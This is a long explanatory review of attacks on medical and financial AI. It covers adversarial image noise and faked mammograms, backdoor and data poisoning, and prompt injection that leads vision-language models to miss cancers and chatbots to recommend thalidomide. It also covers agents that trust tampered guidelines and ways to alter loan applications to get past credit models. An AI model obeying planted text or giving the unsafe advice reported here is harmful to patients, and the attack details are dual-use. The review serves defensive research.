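Experience did not predict which readers would do well. The training clearly helped the reader with 12 years' experience. The reader with 13 years' experience spotted more fakes afterwards but also doubted half of the real images.

These figures can't be used to estimate how often a falsified mammogram would lead to a wrong diagnosis, because the radiologists judged only whether images were real. In a clinic they would not be looking for fakes, but they would have the patient's earlier scans and notes. The detector was also weak, missing 30 of 74 real cancers before any attack. The researchers had also reduced the image resolution to keep the generators stable.

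Bortsova and colleagues consider this sort of falsification less likely than noise, since the generators need a lot of training data and may alter the image in unintended ways. Zhou and colleagues think noise is easier to catch, because the model's wrong answer will not match what a radiologist can see. Noise takes less work and is enough if no radiologist looks at the image, but if one does, the attacker has to change the visible anatomy. Image generators have become much better at that since 2021.

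### Newer imaging models

Pathologists' software increasingly relies on foundation models, large networks that are pre-trained on huge collections of tissue images and then adapted to many tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed one noise pattern using a public model called UNI2-h. They added this pattern to thousands of small images of bowel tissue, which software using each of seven foundation models sorted into nine types. With UNI2-h, accuracy fell to 12.3%, about what guessing would achieve. The other six models were not used to compute the pattern, but accuracy still fell from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath. Computing the pattern took 900 images and about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

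The search looked for a pattern that makes a model's internal description of the altered image as different as possible from its description of the original. Performance on any task that uses this description is therefore likely to suffer. Because the method doesn't aim for a particular wrong answer, it suits a saboteur better than a fraudster, who needs a specific diagnosis. An attacker who already has a copy of a patient's image can do more by tailoring the noise to it. Noise tailored to individual images cut accuracy on them from 97.4% to zero, but had little effect on other images.

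The researchers allowed each pixel to change by up to 20 of 255 brightness levels, nearly eight times the limit that Bortsova and colleagues chose. They describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals. On tissue from a different collection, accuracy fell by only about 20%. They warn that commercial diagnostic products could also be at risk, but they didn't test any. They also didn't test whole slides, where a model combines evidence from many small images.

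Experiments in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) suggest that such attacks work partly because models rely on nonrobust features, which are patterns that help to predict the diagnosis but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. On five sets of medical images, models relying on these features fell to 0% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 levels. Models trained to withstand attacks kept 57% to 74%, though they scored only 73% to 84% on unaltered images.

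*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested seven attacks on seven models and recommends reporting the size and visibility of the change to the input alongside the success rate. Models that answer questions about medical images are also vulnerable. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), ordinary fine-tuned versions dropped to about 25% accuracy under attack.

### Signals and patient records

An electrocardiogram is a series of voltages, so an attacker can search it for a damaging change much as they would search an image's pixels. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that some patterns fool a network when added to any sample. Networks can also fail on slightly altered copies of their training examples.

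Diagnosis codes in patient records are either present or absent, so an attacker can't change them gradually and has to add, delete or swap entries while keeping the history believable. *SurvAttack* (2024) describes a black-box method for doing this to survival models, which estimate how soon a patient is likely to suffer a critical event and can help a hospital decide whom to treat first. The method uses a structured vocabulary of related conditions to find changes that make medical sense, then scores them by how much they matter to the prediction, how noticeable they are and how clinically meaningful they are.

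The scoring is necessary because the number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of codes replaced. Suppose a record contains 40 codes, each with five plausible substitutes. There are 9,880 ways to choose three codes and 125 ways to replace them, which makes over 1.2 million altered records.

Swapping a single diagnosis code may be enough to reverse the order of two patients with similar risk scores. For example, a simple model might add 0.7 to a patient's score for heart failure and 0.3 for unspecified heart disease. If patient A scores 2.1 and patient B scores 1.9, A ranks first. If someone replaces A's heart failure code with the one for unspecified heart disease, A's score falls to 1.7 and B moves ahead. Someone could therefore move B up the ranking by changing only A's record.

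Researchers have studied the weaknesses of survival models much less than those of other models, according to *SurvAttack*. The image results are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a hospital, because patient records have no equivalent of a 1% change in brightness. An attacker can change a record only as far as a clinician or auditor would still believe it, and that limit varies from one record to another.

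### Poisoned training data

In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) tested how poisoned training images affect a model that sorts skin lesions into five types. They used a collection of more than 33,000 skin photographs and Nightshade, a tool that alters images so that models trained on them learn the wrong associations. After training on poisoned images, the classifier missed more cases and produced more false alarms. They don't report what share of the training images they altered.

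Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, drew on 41 earlier security studies to estimate how many poisoned samples an attack needs. They concluded that 100 to 500 can be enough to plant a backdoor, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, and that the number of samples matters more than their share of the training set. These results were measured, but many come from general photo collections or standard language tests, and only some from medical images.

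Abtahi and colleagues open their paper with a hypothetical case. An insider slips about 250 poisoned images into a training set of a million, and a hospital network's radiology model starts to miss early lung cancers in particular demographic groups. Nobody finds the cause for years. The paper's eight attack scenarios are also hypothetical. In one, which they mark as having no precedent, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to pose as patients with scripted symptoms, so that the false histories end up in the training data. Their estimates of how long hospitals would take to detect poisoning, commonly 6 to 12 months, are expert judgement.

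Poisoning 250 images may not be enough in the opening case. In a typical backdoor experiment, only the poisoned images carry the trigger, so clean images do not weaken its link to the wrong answer, however many there are. Abtahi and colleagues add that the model trains on each poisoned image several times, so 250 images provide 750 to 1,250 exposures. But a million ordinary scans would probably include many correctly labelled cancers from the targeted group, and the model would train on those repeatedly too. The attacker would probably need more poisoned images, or an added mark on the intended victims' scans.

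### Why not simply change the report?

Many readers of this research object that an attacker who can alter a scan could just as easily alter the report or submit someone else's scan, so nobody would bother to compute adversarial noise.

An intruder who controls both a hospital's image archive and its patient records has little need to alter a scan, because they can type a false finding into the record. The one reason to alter it is that the next doctor to open the original scan may notice that it contradicts the false report. Removing the tumour from a mammogram makes the image agree with the report. Adding faint noise does not, because the tumour is still visible.

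The objection is weaker when the model belongs to somebody else. A dermatologist who sends a photograph to an insurer can't edit the output of the insurer's model. Finlayson and colleagues stress that the sender needs no access to the model or the computers it runs on. Their reply applies to insurance claims and drug trials, where the sender may gain from a wrong answer, but not to a radiologist who uses a model to check her own readings. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to ask whether users have a motive to manipulate the output and whether they could alter the input without being caught.

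The dermatologist could still send a photograph of another patient's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues answer that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones, or search its files for duplicates. An image altered with adversarial noise would pass both checks because it would still be identifiable as the patient's. But fraudsters have this reason to use noise only if insurers run such checks. Otherwise, swapping images is easier and takes no expertise. The 2019 article by Finlayson and colleagues also describes fraudsters turning to noise only after insurers start to verify that the mole in the picture is the patient's.

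An attacker can also apply a patch before an image is taken, though this works only where nobody looks at the images. If an ophthalmologist fixed a patch to the camera lens, every image would contain it from the start, and a check for later tampering would find nothing.

Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, expects that many doctors who would never submit a fake image would be comfortable rotating a real one, or picking the most favourable of several. That is plausible, but it suggests only that doctors would use the mildest manipulations, and the *Science* article itself describes adding computed noise as overt fraud. Finlayson also concedes that attacks on imaging systems were not very realistic in 2019, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image models to approve anything.

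In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) makes a different criticism of the article. He points out that adversarial inputs closely resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and warns that the article's recommendations may do more harm than good. In one of the article's own hypothetical cases, a physician is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller that an insurer's model would refuse, so she words the record in a way she knows will get approval. This corrects an error if she is right about the patient but causes one if she is wrong.

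### The record of real attacks

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had yet to be found in health care, although cruder manipulation of claims was extremely common. In his FAQ, Finlayson said he thought people were unlikely to use such attacks to hurt patients. He compared them to pacemaker hacks, which had been possible for more than a decade, though few people seemed motivated to carry them out. He also considered adversarial attacks far from the biggest concern in medical machine learning, and worried more about models being used on patients unlike those in their training data.

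Nearly seven years later, Abtahi and colleagues still illustrated their warning with hypothetical cases. The experiments by Finlayson, Bortsova, Zhou, Wang and their colleagues all used research models and stored images, so they document no harm to patients either.

Such harm would be difficult to recognise, and a hospital would need some record of the original scan to prove tampering. Finlayson and colleagues propose that imaging devices compute a checksum of each image at capture and store it securely, so that investigators could compare it with the file that reached the model.

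## How do attacks change what medical language models say?

A few sentences of ordinary text can be enough to make a language model give bad medical advice if they reach it along with the patient's data. The attacker doesn't have to compute anything. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, hostile text made models miss cancers, recommend a drug that causes birth defects and accept guidelines with the safety warnings removed. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, and the evidence on the newer models comes mainly from outside medicine.

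### One channel for data and instructions

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a hospital's tool summarises a referral letter, it joins its own instructions, the doctor's question and the letter into one text. The model then predicts what comes next, one token at a time. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in a document. But this priority is only a learned tendency, so a sentence in the letter can still influence the output as an instruction would.

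Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending a database its commands and data separately. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the model knows but does not say* that language models have no equivalent safeguard. A model can't disregard everything in a letter that reads like an instruction, because medical letters contain many legitimate ones, such as a note to stop aspirin a week before surgery. Writing inside a scan can also act as an instruction, because a vision-language model, which reads pictures as well as text, converts images into the same internal form as words.

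Hostile text can reach a model through any text or image it receives. A scan from an outside radiologist may reach the hospital on an unprotected disc, and a referral letter may contain notes copied from other systems. An application that looks up guidelines may retrieve a page that somebody has altered. A malicious browser extension can add text to a question after the user presses "send". The application's vendor also writes instructions that users never see, so an intruder or dishonest employee there could change every customer's answers at once. Researchers have tried all of these routes, but they usually inserted the text themselves, so their success rates don't account for the difficulty of getting it into a real system.

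### Hidden text in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients: three each of CT scans, MRI scans, ultrasound scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without added text meant to make the model overlook the lesion. They put this text in the question, in the image or in an earlier image in the same conversation. A physician judged every answer and counted it as harmless if the model refused to give false information or mentioned that it had been told to ignore a lesion.

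| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attack success rate, which the researchers defined as the rise in missed lesions, ranged from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o. The paper reports 594 attacks in total, but its counts for the four models add up to 509. Even without an attack, all four models missed too many lesions for any clinic to rely on them. A fifth model, Gemini 1.5, was left out because its safeguards prevented it from reading radiology images.

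Tiny or low-contrast text, which a person would hardly notice, worked about as well as plain text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast weakened the attack on the two Claude models. Text in an earlier image did less harm overall than text in the question or the image itself.

Clusmann and colleagues also tried three mitigations: adding a sentence reminding the model to behave ethically, using a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation, and combining the two. None of these helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy may have added little because it received the same image, including the hostile text.

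Surgical video gave similar results. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a forgotten sponge. With false text on screen throughout the clip, the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 50%, and that of Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 16%. Text shown only briefly reduced accuracy less. The attack made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. On ten clips with bleeding and false on-screen text, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%.

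### Conversations with patients

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who changes a patient's messages on their way to a chatbot. In each of 12 scenarios, the attacker tries to make the chatbot recommend something unsafe, such as red ginseng for a patient in cancer treatment, the opioid oxycodone for a cough, or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Some injected prompts use the patient's own details, and others cite invented studies or guidelines.

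Each dialogue had six turns. The injection came in the third turn, and the researchers checked the model's main recommendation in the fourth. They ran every scenario three times on each of three inexpensive models, with and without the injection, for a total of 216 dialogues. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in every attacked dialogue. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36, but refused all three times to recommend thalidomide.

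At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice was still present in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues (69.4%). The attack does not account for all of this, because 10 of 36 control dialogues in the opioid scenarios also contained mildly inappropriate recommendations at that point. Unsafe advice persisted in half of the attacked opioid dialogues.

Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three October 2025 flagship models. Code in the browser added hidden text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four of five. No model recommended it in its five control runs.

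Five runs are enough to show that the attack can work. If the injection had no effect and five of a model's ten runs went wrong by chance, all five would fall among the attacked runs only once in 252 times. But five runs give only a rough estimate of how often the attack works. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 48% to 100%, and four out of five with one from about 28% to 99%, so the results can't be used to rank the three models. The test also covers only one scenario, and more runs of it would not show how the models respond to others.

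An attacker who controls the patient's browser could also rewrite the chatbot's replies without involving the model. The one advantage of manipulating the model is that it will then generate answers that support the false advice when the patient asks follow-up questions. Attacks are more worrying when the attacker can reach a document the model reads but not the patient's screen.

### Altered instructions and poisoned training

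Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, studied attacks from the vendor's side. They accessed OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, as a vendor might, and used about 200 hospital discharge notes as test cases. They altered the application's hidden instructions in one attack and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples with harmful answers in the other. The attacks aimed to make the models discourage COVID-19 vaccination, recommend ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (which can cause serious bleeding), and order unnecessary scans.

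| Share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended it | No attack | Altered instructions | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88% | 6% | 20% |
| The dangerous drug combination | 1% | 61% | 60% |
| MRI scan | 30% | 94% | 97% |

Open models, which anyone can download, changed in much the same way. Newer models were no safer than older ones, and Llama 3.3 was easier to attack than the Llama 2 models. Even without an attack, the models recommended the vaccine to anywhere from 8% to 100% of the same patients, so a buyer would have had trouble spotting a change in the vaccine advice from the recommendation rate alone.

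Standard medical exams did little to reveal the attacks either. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned data scored within about three points of those fine-tuned on clean data. The largest gap on any of the three exams was 6.5 points, for the drug attack on PubMedQA.

Yang and colleagues tested two defences. Rewording the input before it reaches the model lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o by an average of 33% for altered instructions and 43% for poisoned fine-tuning. It did much less for Llama 3.3, and an attacker who included reworded inputs in the fine-tuning could largely get around it. The other defence shrinks the unusually large parameter values that poisoned fine-tuning tends to leave in a model. It cut the success rate of the X-ray attack on Llama 3.3 from 100% to 72% but helped less with other tasks. It also requires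 access to the parameters, which a customer of a hosted model doesn't have.

An attacker can also poison the much larger body of text a model first learns from. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, inserted medical misinformation into The Pile, a public collection of training text. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the data raised harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. In a training set of a trillion tokens, that share is ten million tokens.

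The effect is far smaller than in the fine-tuning attack, where poisoned examples made up a large share of the data and changed most answers on a chosen topic. Poisoning the original training text is a greater threat to rarely discussed subjects, because there are fewer accurate passages to outweigh the false claims. Alber and colleagues found that the names of specific medications were among the rarest medical terms in The Pile.

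Their defence compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of harmful outputs, and 81.3% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. It checks only what an answer contains, so it needs no information about how the model went wrong, but it would not detect a missing diagnosis.

### Diagnoses that disappear

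Omissions are hard to notice when reading only the answer. Hauke and colleagues planted text in 50 hospital discharge letters to make the open model Gemma 3 leave diagnoses out of its summaries. The summary of one letter about kidney cancer contained only general reassurance. A second language model judged the summaries without the letters and flagged 2 of the 50. Two physicians rated a sample of the same kind of answers and flagged almost none of the omissions.

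The judge also read descriptions of the model's internal activity. These came from a pair of models, one that puts the activity into words and one that tries to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. Using the descriptions, the judge flagged 49 of the 50 manipulated cases and wrongly flagged one of the 50 clean letters.

This method was much less effective when the attack added something plausible. In another test, the injected text imitated the markers that separate the parts of a conversation, and Gemma recommended a particular blood pressure drug for all 50 patients. The judge flagged none of these cases from the answers and only seven from the descriptions. With Llama 3.3, the judge flagged the same attack no more often than it flagged clean letters.

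A hospital could catch many omissions by comparing the summary with the letter, which neither the judge nor the physicians were asked to do. But this would use up much of the time the summary was meant to save. Reading the model's internal activity is quicker, but if the model is closed and runs on a provider's servers, only the provider can do it.

### Agents that read and write records

An agent is a language model that can use software tools, which in a hospital may include the patient record. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents that can look up laboratory results and clinical notes, order drugs and scans, make referrals and send messages to patients. In a hospital, planted text could lead such an agent to place a real order. The text could also spread, because anything the agent writes into the record becomes input for the next agent that reads it.

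Agents often have to choose which source to trust. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 invented cases, each with a genuine guideline excerpt and a tampered copy. The models chose the tampered copy 40.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They did worst when the tampering had removed a drug warning, choosing the tampered copy in 61.7% of those cases.

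The order of the two excerpts mattered more than which model was used. Models picked the first excerpt 72.7% of the time, so they were right in 82.3% of cases when the genuine guideline came first and 36.7% when it came second. The test used no real tools or records, and many of the models were small. It also forced a choice between two near-identical texts, whereas a hospital could have its agent use a fixed, verified set of guidelines.

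Some developers have a team of AI agents discuss a case, hoping they will correct one another. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added one misleading passage to each of 591 medical exam questions and counted how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's choice. With the open model Qwen, the rate was 28.7% for a single model and 26.8% and 21.7% for two kinds of team. With Llama 3.3, a team did worse than a single model, at 60.9% against 52.2%.

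Voting helps only if the agents make different mistakes. If five agents each have a 30% chance of being wrong and err independently, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. If they all err together because of one misleading passage, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, no better than a single agent. In the teams that Sakib and colleagues tested, every agent read the same record, including the planted passage.

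Existing defences stopped most planted passages that gave the model an instruction, but often missed those written like a colleague's opinion. Even with the best defence, a note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists misled Qwen in 31% of cases and Llama in 44%. But when the researchers asked the same models to check the planted text against the patient's symptoms and test results, the models rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases where it had misled them.

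The researchers turned this into a defence that checks each opinion in the record against the recorded findings, removes any that the findings don't support, and asks the system to decide again. It cut the attack success rate to between 3.7% and 7.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered questions. On another test, with free-text answers, it had a smaller effect, reducing harmful responses from 27–33% to 12–20%. The defence assumes the findings are true, so it does not address convincingly forged test results.

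Agents can also be unsafe when the harmful request comes directly from the user. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested medical agents by telling them to prescribe a drug the patient was allergic to. The agents did so about 47% of the time on average, and 67% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-5.2 at ordinary clinical tasks but no more secure. The clinician approval that Goh and colleagues propose should stop many dangerous prescriptions, but it would help less when an agent omits a diagnosis, because the clinician would have nothing to reject.

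### Newer models

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic states that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result to that date on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that the next versions improved further against indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when attacks came through the chat, but a higher one when they came through tools and outside content. A clinical agent that reads referral letters is exposed to the second kind of attack.

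Results also depend on the task and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have reached that level after eight. The slower rise suggests that some attacks work within a few tries, while others almost never work however often the attacker repeats them. An attacker who can send a hospital many letters would benefit from repeated attempts.

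Recent models differed widely in outside tests. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), which tests agents in shared office workspaces, attacks succeeded 8% of the time on average against Claude Opus 5, 20% against Sonnet 5 and 33% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several models resisted prompt injection well but still ran harmful scripts the attacker had supplied. Gemini 3.8 Flash also had the highest score for completing its tasks, so a hospital that chose an agent on usefulness alone could pick one of the easier ones to attack.

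Yang and colleagues studied attacks in which somebody alters the vendor's own instructions. Because models are trained to follow those instructions, better resistance to planted text would not solve this problem.

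## How do attacks affect fraud detection and credit scoring?

Fraud detectors and credit scoring models mostly use tabular data. Each row is a payment or a loan application, and each column records one fact about it, such as the amount, the time or the applicant's income. An attacker has to change some of these facts to change the model's output, but has no control over many of them. Researchers who ignore this constraint report very effective attacks. When one team tested its altered fraud attempts on a live system, about one in seven went undetected.

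### Why tables are harder to attack than images

Table fields limit what an attacker can change more than image pixels do. A pixel can take any brightness from 0 to 255, and a small change still leaves a valid image. But a yes-or-no field can't hold 0.6, a payment can't be negative, and a card can't be part Visa and part Mastercard. Fields also depend on one another. The instalment on a loan follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so an applicant who changes one of these also changes the instalment.

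Attack limits designed for images don't exclude impossible records, so Silva, Maia and colleagues, in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), built a testing tool that gives less weight to altered rows that break the rules for a valid record or differ too much from the original. Zeng, Bi and colleagues found in *FraudBench* (2026) that how testers apply such rules can determine whether a model looks safe.

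Attackers also control only some of the fields. A loan applicant states the purpose of the loan, but a credit bureau supplies the record of missed payments. A fraudster chooses the amount, time and recipient of a transfer, but the detector mostly uses figures the bank calculates from the account's history, such as how the amount compares with the customer's usual transfers. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, point out that an attacker can't set these figures directly and has to find a series of real transfers that produces them.

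Fraud is also rare, making up 492 of 284,807 payments (0.17%) in one widely used card dataset. A model trained on such data gives almost every payment a low score, so banks set the decision threshold well below 0.5. To get a fraudulent payment accepted, an attacker has to alter it enough to bring its score below that threshold.

Unlike darkening a pixel in an image, most changes to financial data also have a drawback for the attacker. For example, a fraudster who halves a payment to avoid suspicion steals half as much.

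### A worked loan application

Suppose a lender adds up risk points and rejects any application that scores above 50. It charges interest of 1% a month. One applicant's form looks like this:

| Field | Value | Points | Can the applicant change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | 2 | 30 (15 each) | No, a credit bureau supplies it |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | −24 (−1 per €100) | By about €100 before the lender asks for proof |
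| Loan amount | €12,000 | 24 (2 per €1,000) | Yes, but a smaller loan brings less money |
| Term | 60 months | 10 (0 for 36 months) | Yes, but only to 36 months |
| Purpose | Paying off debts | 8 (3 for home improvements) | Yes, and nobody checks |
| Instalment as a share of income | 11% | 11 (1 per percentage point, rounded) | Only by changing other fields |
| Total | | 59 | |

The applicant needs to lose nine points for approval. An attack designed for images might remove them by cutting the missed payments from 2 to 1.4, but a real record can't show 1.4 missed payments. Shortening the term removes ten points, but it also raises the instalment from €267 to €399, or 17% of income, which adds six back. The score is then 55, and the lender still rejects the application.

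Now suppose the applicant falsely gives home improvements as the purpose, overstates their income by €100 and asks for €11,000. The new purpose removes five points, the higher income removes one and the smaller loan removes two. The instalment drops to 10% of stated income, which removes one more. The score is now exactly 50, and the lender approves the loan. By telling the truth, the applicant could have borrowed at most €9,000 over the same 60 months, so the two lies gained them €2,000 of credit.

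### From the laboratory to a live system

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) was among the first papers to adapt attacks on image classifiers to fraud detection. The Sony team used a public set of 1,000 German loan applications and treated the 300 rejected ones as frauds. At first, all three attack methods failed completely. The attack software stopped altering an application as soon as its risk score fell below 0.5, but the model's threshold was 0.192, so the altered applications still counted as risky.

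Once the researchers gave the software the right threshold, the success rate rose to 100%, but many of the altered applications were impossible. With one method, 87% of the values were unrealistic. The success rate stayed at 100% even after the researchers made the software correct such values and leave alone four fields that they thought an applicant couldn't change, including age and credit history.

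In one case, the only change needed was to the applicant's current account, which went from a balance of under 200 Deutschmarks to no account. This lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. The researchers counted this field as one that an applicant can change, but a bank that holds the account would know that it exists. The 100% figure therefore depends partly on the researchers' guesses about what a lender would check.

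Cartella and colleagues also tested a fraud detection system that was in use at the time. They altered 44 frauds to fool a stand-in model, then submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six (13.6%) without a human check. With only 44 attempts, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 27%, and the researchers kept all details of the system confidential. The result is still more informative than the laboratory one because the system was not built for the experiment. One success in seven could be enough for a fraudster who loses little from the six failures.

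### Transfer between card-fraud detectors

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack on one type of model also works on another, using the card dataset with 492 frauds. The first target was a logistic regression model that caught 92% of frauds, although only 17% of its alarms were real frauds. The one-step gradient attack changed every field by 2.2 and cut the share of frauds caught to 56%. Larger changes did no further damage.

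The researchers then tested the 36 altered frauds that had fooled this model on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no gradient for an attacker to follow. The random forest missed 34 of them, or 94%. Both models had learned from the same data, and shared training data had also helped attacks transfer between diagnostic models. The 94% covers only altered frauds that had already fooled the first model, so it is not the chance that any given fraud would get past the random forest.

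It is unclear whether a fraudster could make these changes. To protect cardholders, the dataset's publishers replaced 28 of its 30 fields with anonymous mathematical combinations of the original ones. In Fok and colleagues' example, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, which a fraudster could easily arrange. But one of the combinations went from −0.15 to −2.35, and nobody outside the bank can tell what kind of purchase would cause that change, or whether any would.

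### Ranking, calibration and expected loss

Lenders use a credit model's scores to accept or reject applicants, price loans and set aside reserves. They therefore need the model to be well calibrated, so that about 10% of applicants given a 10% risk of default do default. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) measured how an attack affects both calibration and the AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for diagnostic models. The attacker had full access to a small neural network and could change each input field by up to 0.05 of its standard deviation, a measure of how much the field normally varies.

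The attack cut the AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. The calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, rose from 0.045 to 0.081. Baviskar then tried adversarial training, which adds altered examples with the correct labels to the training data. Under attack, the retrained model's AUC was 0.666, so the training recovered only about a tenth of the loss. But the calibration error fell to about 0.03, below the original model's 0.045 without an attack. Adversarial training would have helped a lender set interest rates, but it would not have helped much in telling good borrowers from bad ones.

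Baviskar also reports that the attack raised expected loss by 5%. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the amount owed and by the share the lender would not recover. The probability comes from the model under attack, so the 5% is a change in the model's forecast and is weak evidence of how much money the lender would lose.

Suppose a lender has 100 loans and loses €5,000 on each default. Twenty borrowers will default, and the model gives each of them a 40% risk and the other 80 a 15% risk. It correctly forecasts 8 + 12 = 20 defaults and a €100,000 loss. Baviskar's attack pushes every score in the wrong direction. If each score moves by five percentage points, the forecast rises to 7 + 16 = 23 defaults and a €115,000 loss. But safe borrowers have no reason to make themselves look risky. If only the 20 who will default manipulate their applications, the forecast loss falls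 to €95,000, even though the lender is now more likely to approve people who won't repay.

The study has other weaknesses. It is the work of one independent researcher. The abstract mentions fraud detection, but the results come from a single credit dataset that the paper doesn't name. The paper also inverts the formula for the decision threshold that minimizes cost, so a lender using it would reject fewer applicants if it stood to lose more from each missed default.

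*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on three types of model, using loan data from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with investors. The attacks changed only the fields that applicants control. Training a model against one gradient attack also protected it against other gradient attacks, but did little against abrupt random changes to the data. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection.

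### Are attacks worse in a crisis?

In a second paper, *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025), Baviskar reports that attacks do nearly twice as much damage in periods of economic stress. Baviskar sorted Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, and trained one model on loans from calm periods and another on loans from volatile ones. Baviskar then ran the same attack on both models.

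| Effect of the attack | Calm periods | Stress periods |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUC | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Fall in accuracy | 40.5 points | 38.2 points |
| Rise in expected loss | 212.5% | 197.8% |
| Rise in missed defaults, flagging the riskiest 50% | 1.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Rise in missed defaults, flagging the riskiest 10% | 4.3 points | 4.1 points |

The headline figure of 1.97 is the ratio of the fall in AUC in stress periods to the fall in calm periods. When the lender flagged half of all borrowers, missed defaults also rose much more in stress periods. By the other three measures in the table, the attack did slightly more damage in calm periods.

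A stronger reason to doubt the result is that both models had an AUC of 1.0000 before the attack, meaning they ranked practically every defaulter above every other borrower. No lender can predict default that well, and the *FraudBench* models did only moderately better than chance on Lending Club data. Baviskar's models most likely had access to facts recorded after the loan began, such as money recovered from defaulters, which Lending Club's public files include. Applicants couldn't have altered those facts, because they didn't exist at the time of the application.

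Some of the figures are also impossible. In the calm period, 17.4% of borrowers defaulted, so a lender that flagged only the riskiest 10% would miss more than 40% of defaults, but the paper reports 2.9%. The United States was also not in recession in 2014 or 2015, so "stress" here means little more than a volatile stock market. The experiment is therefore not good evidence for Baviskar's plausible suggestion that a downturn could put more applicants close to the threshold, where a small change reverses the decision.

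### When missed fraud becomes training data

Banks regularly retrain their fraud detectors on recent payments. If the detector misses a fraudulent payment and nobody reports it, the payment is labelled legitimate in the next training set. A fraudster can therefore poison the data without breaking into the bank's systems or altering any labels directly.

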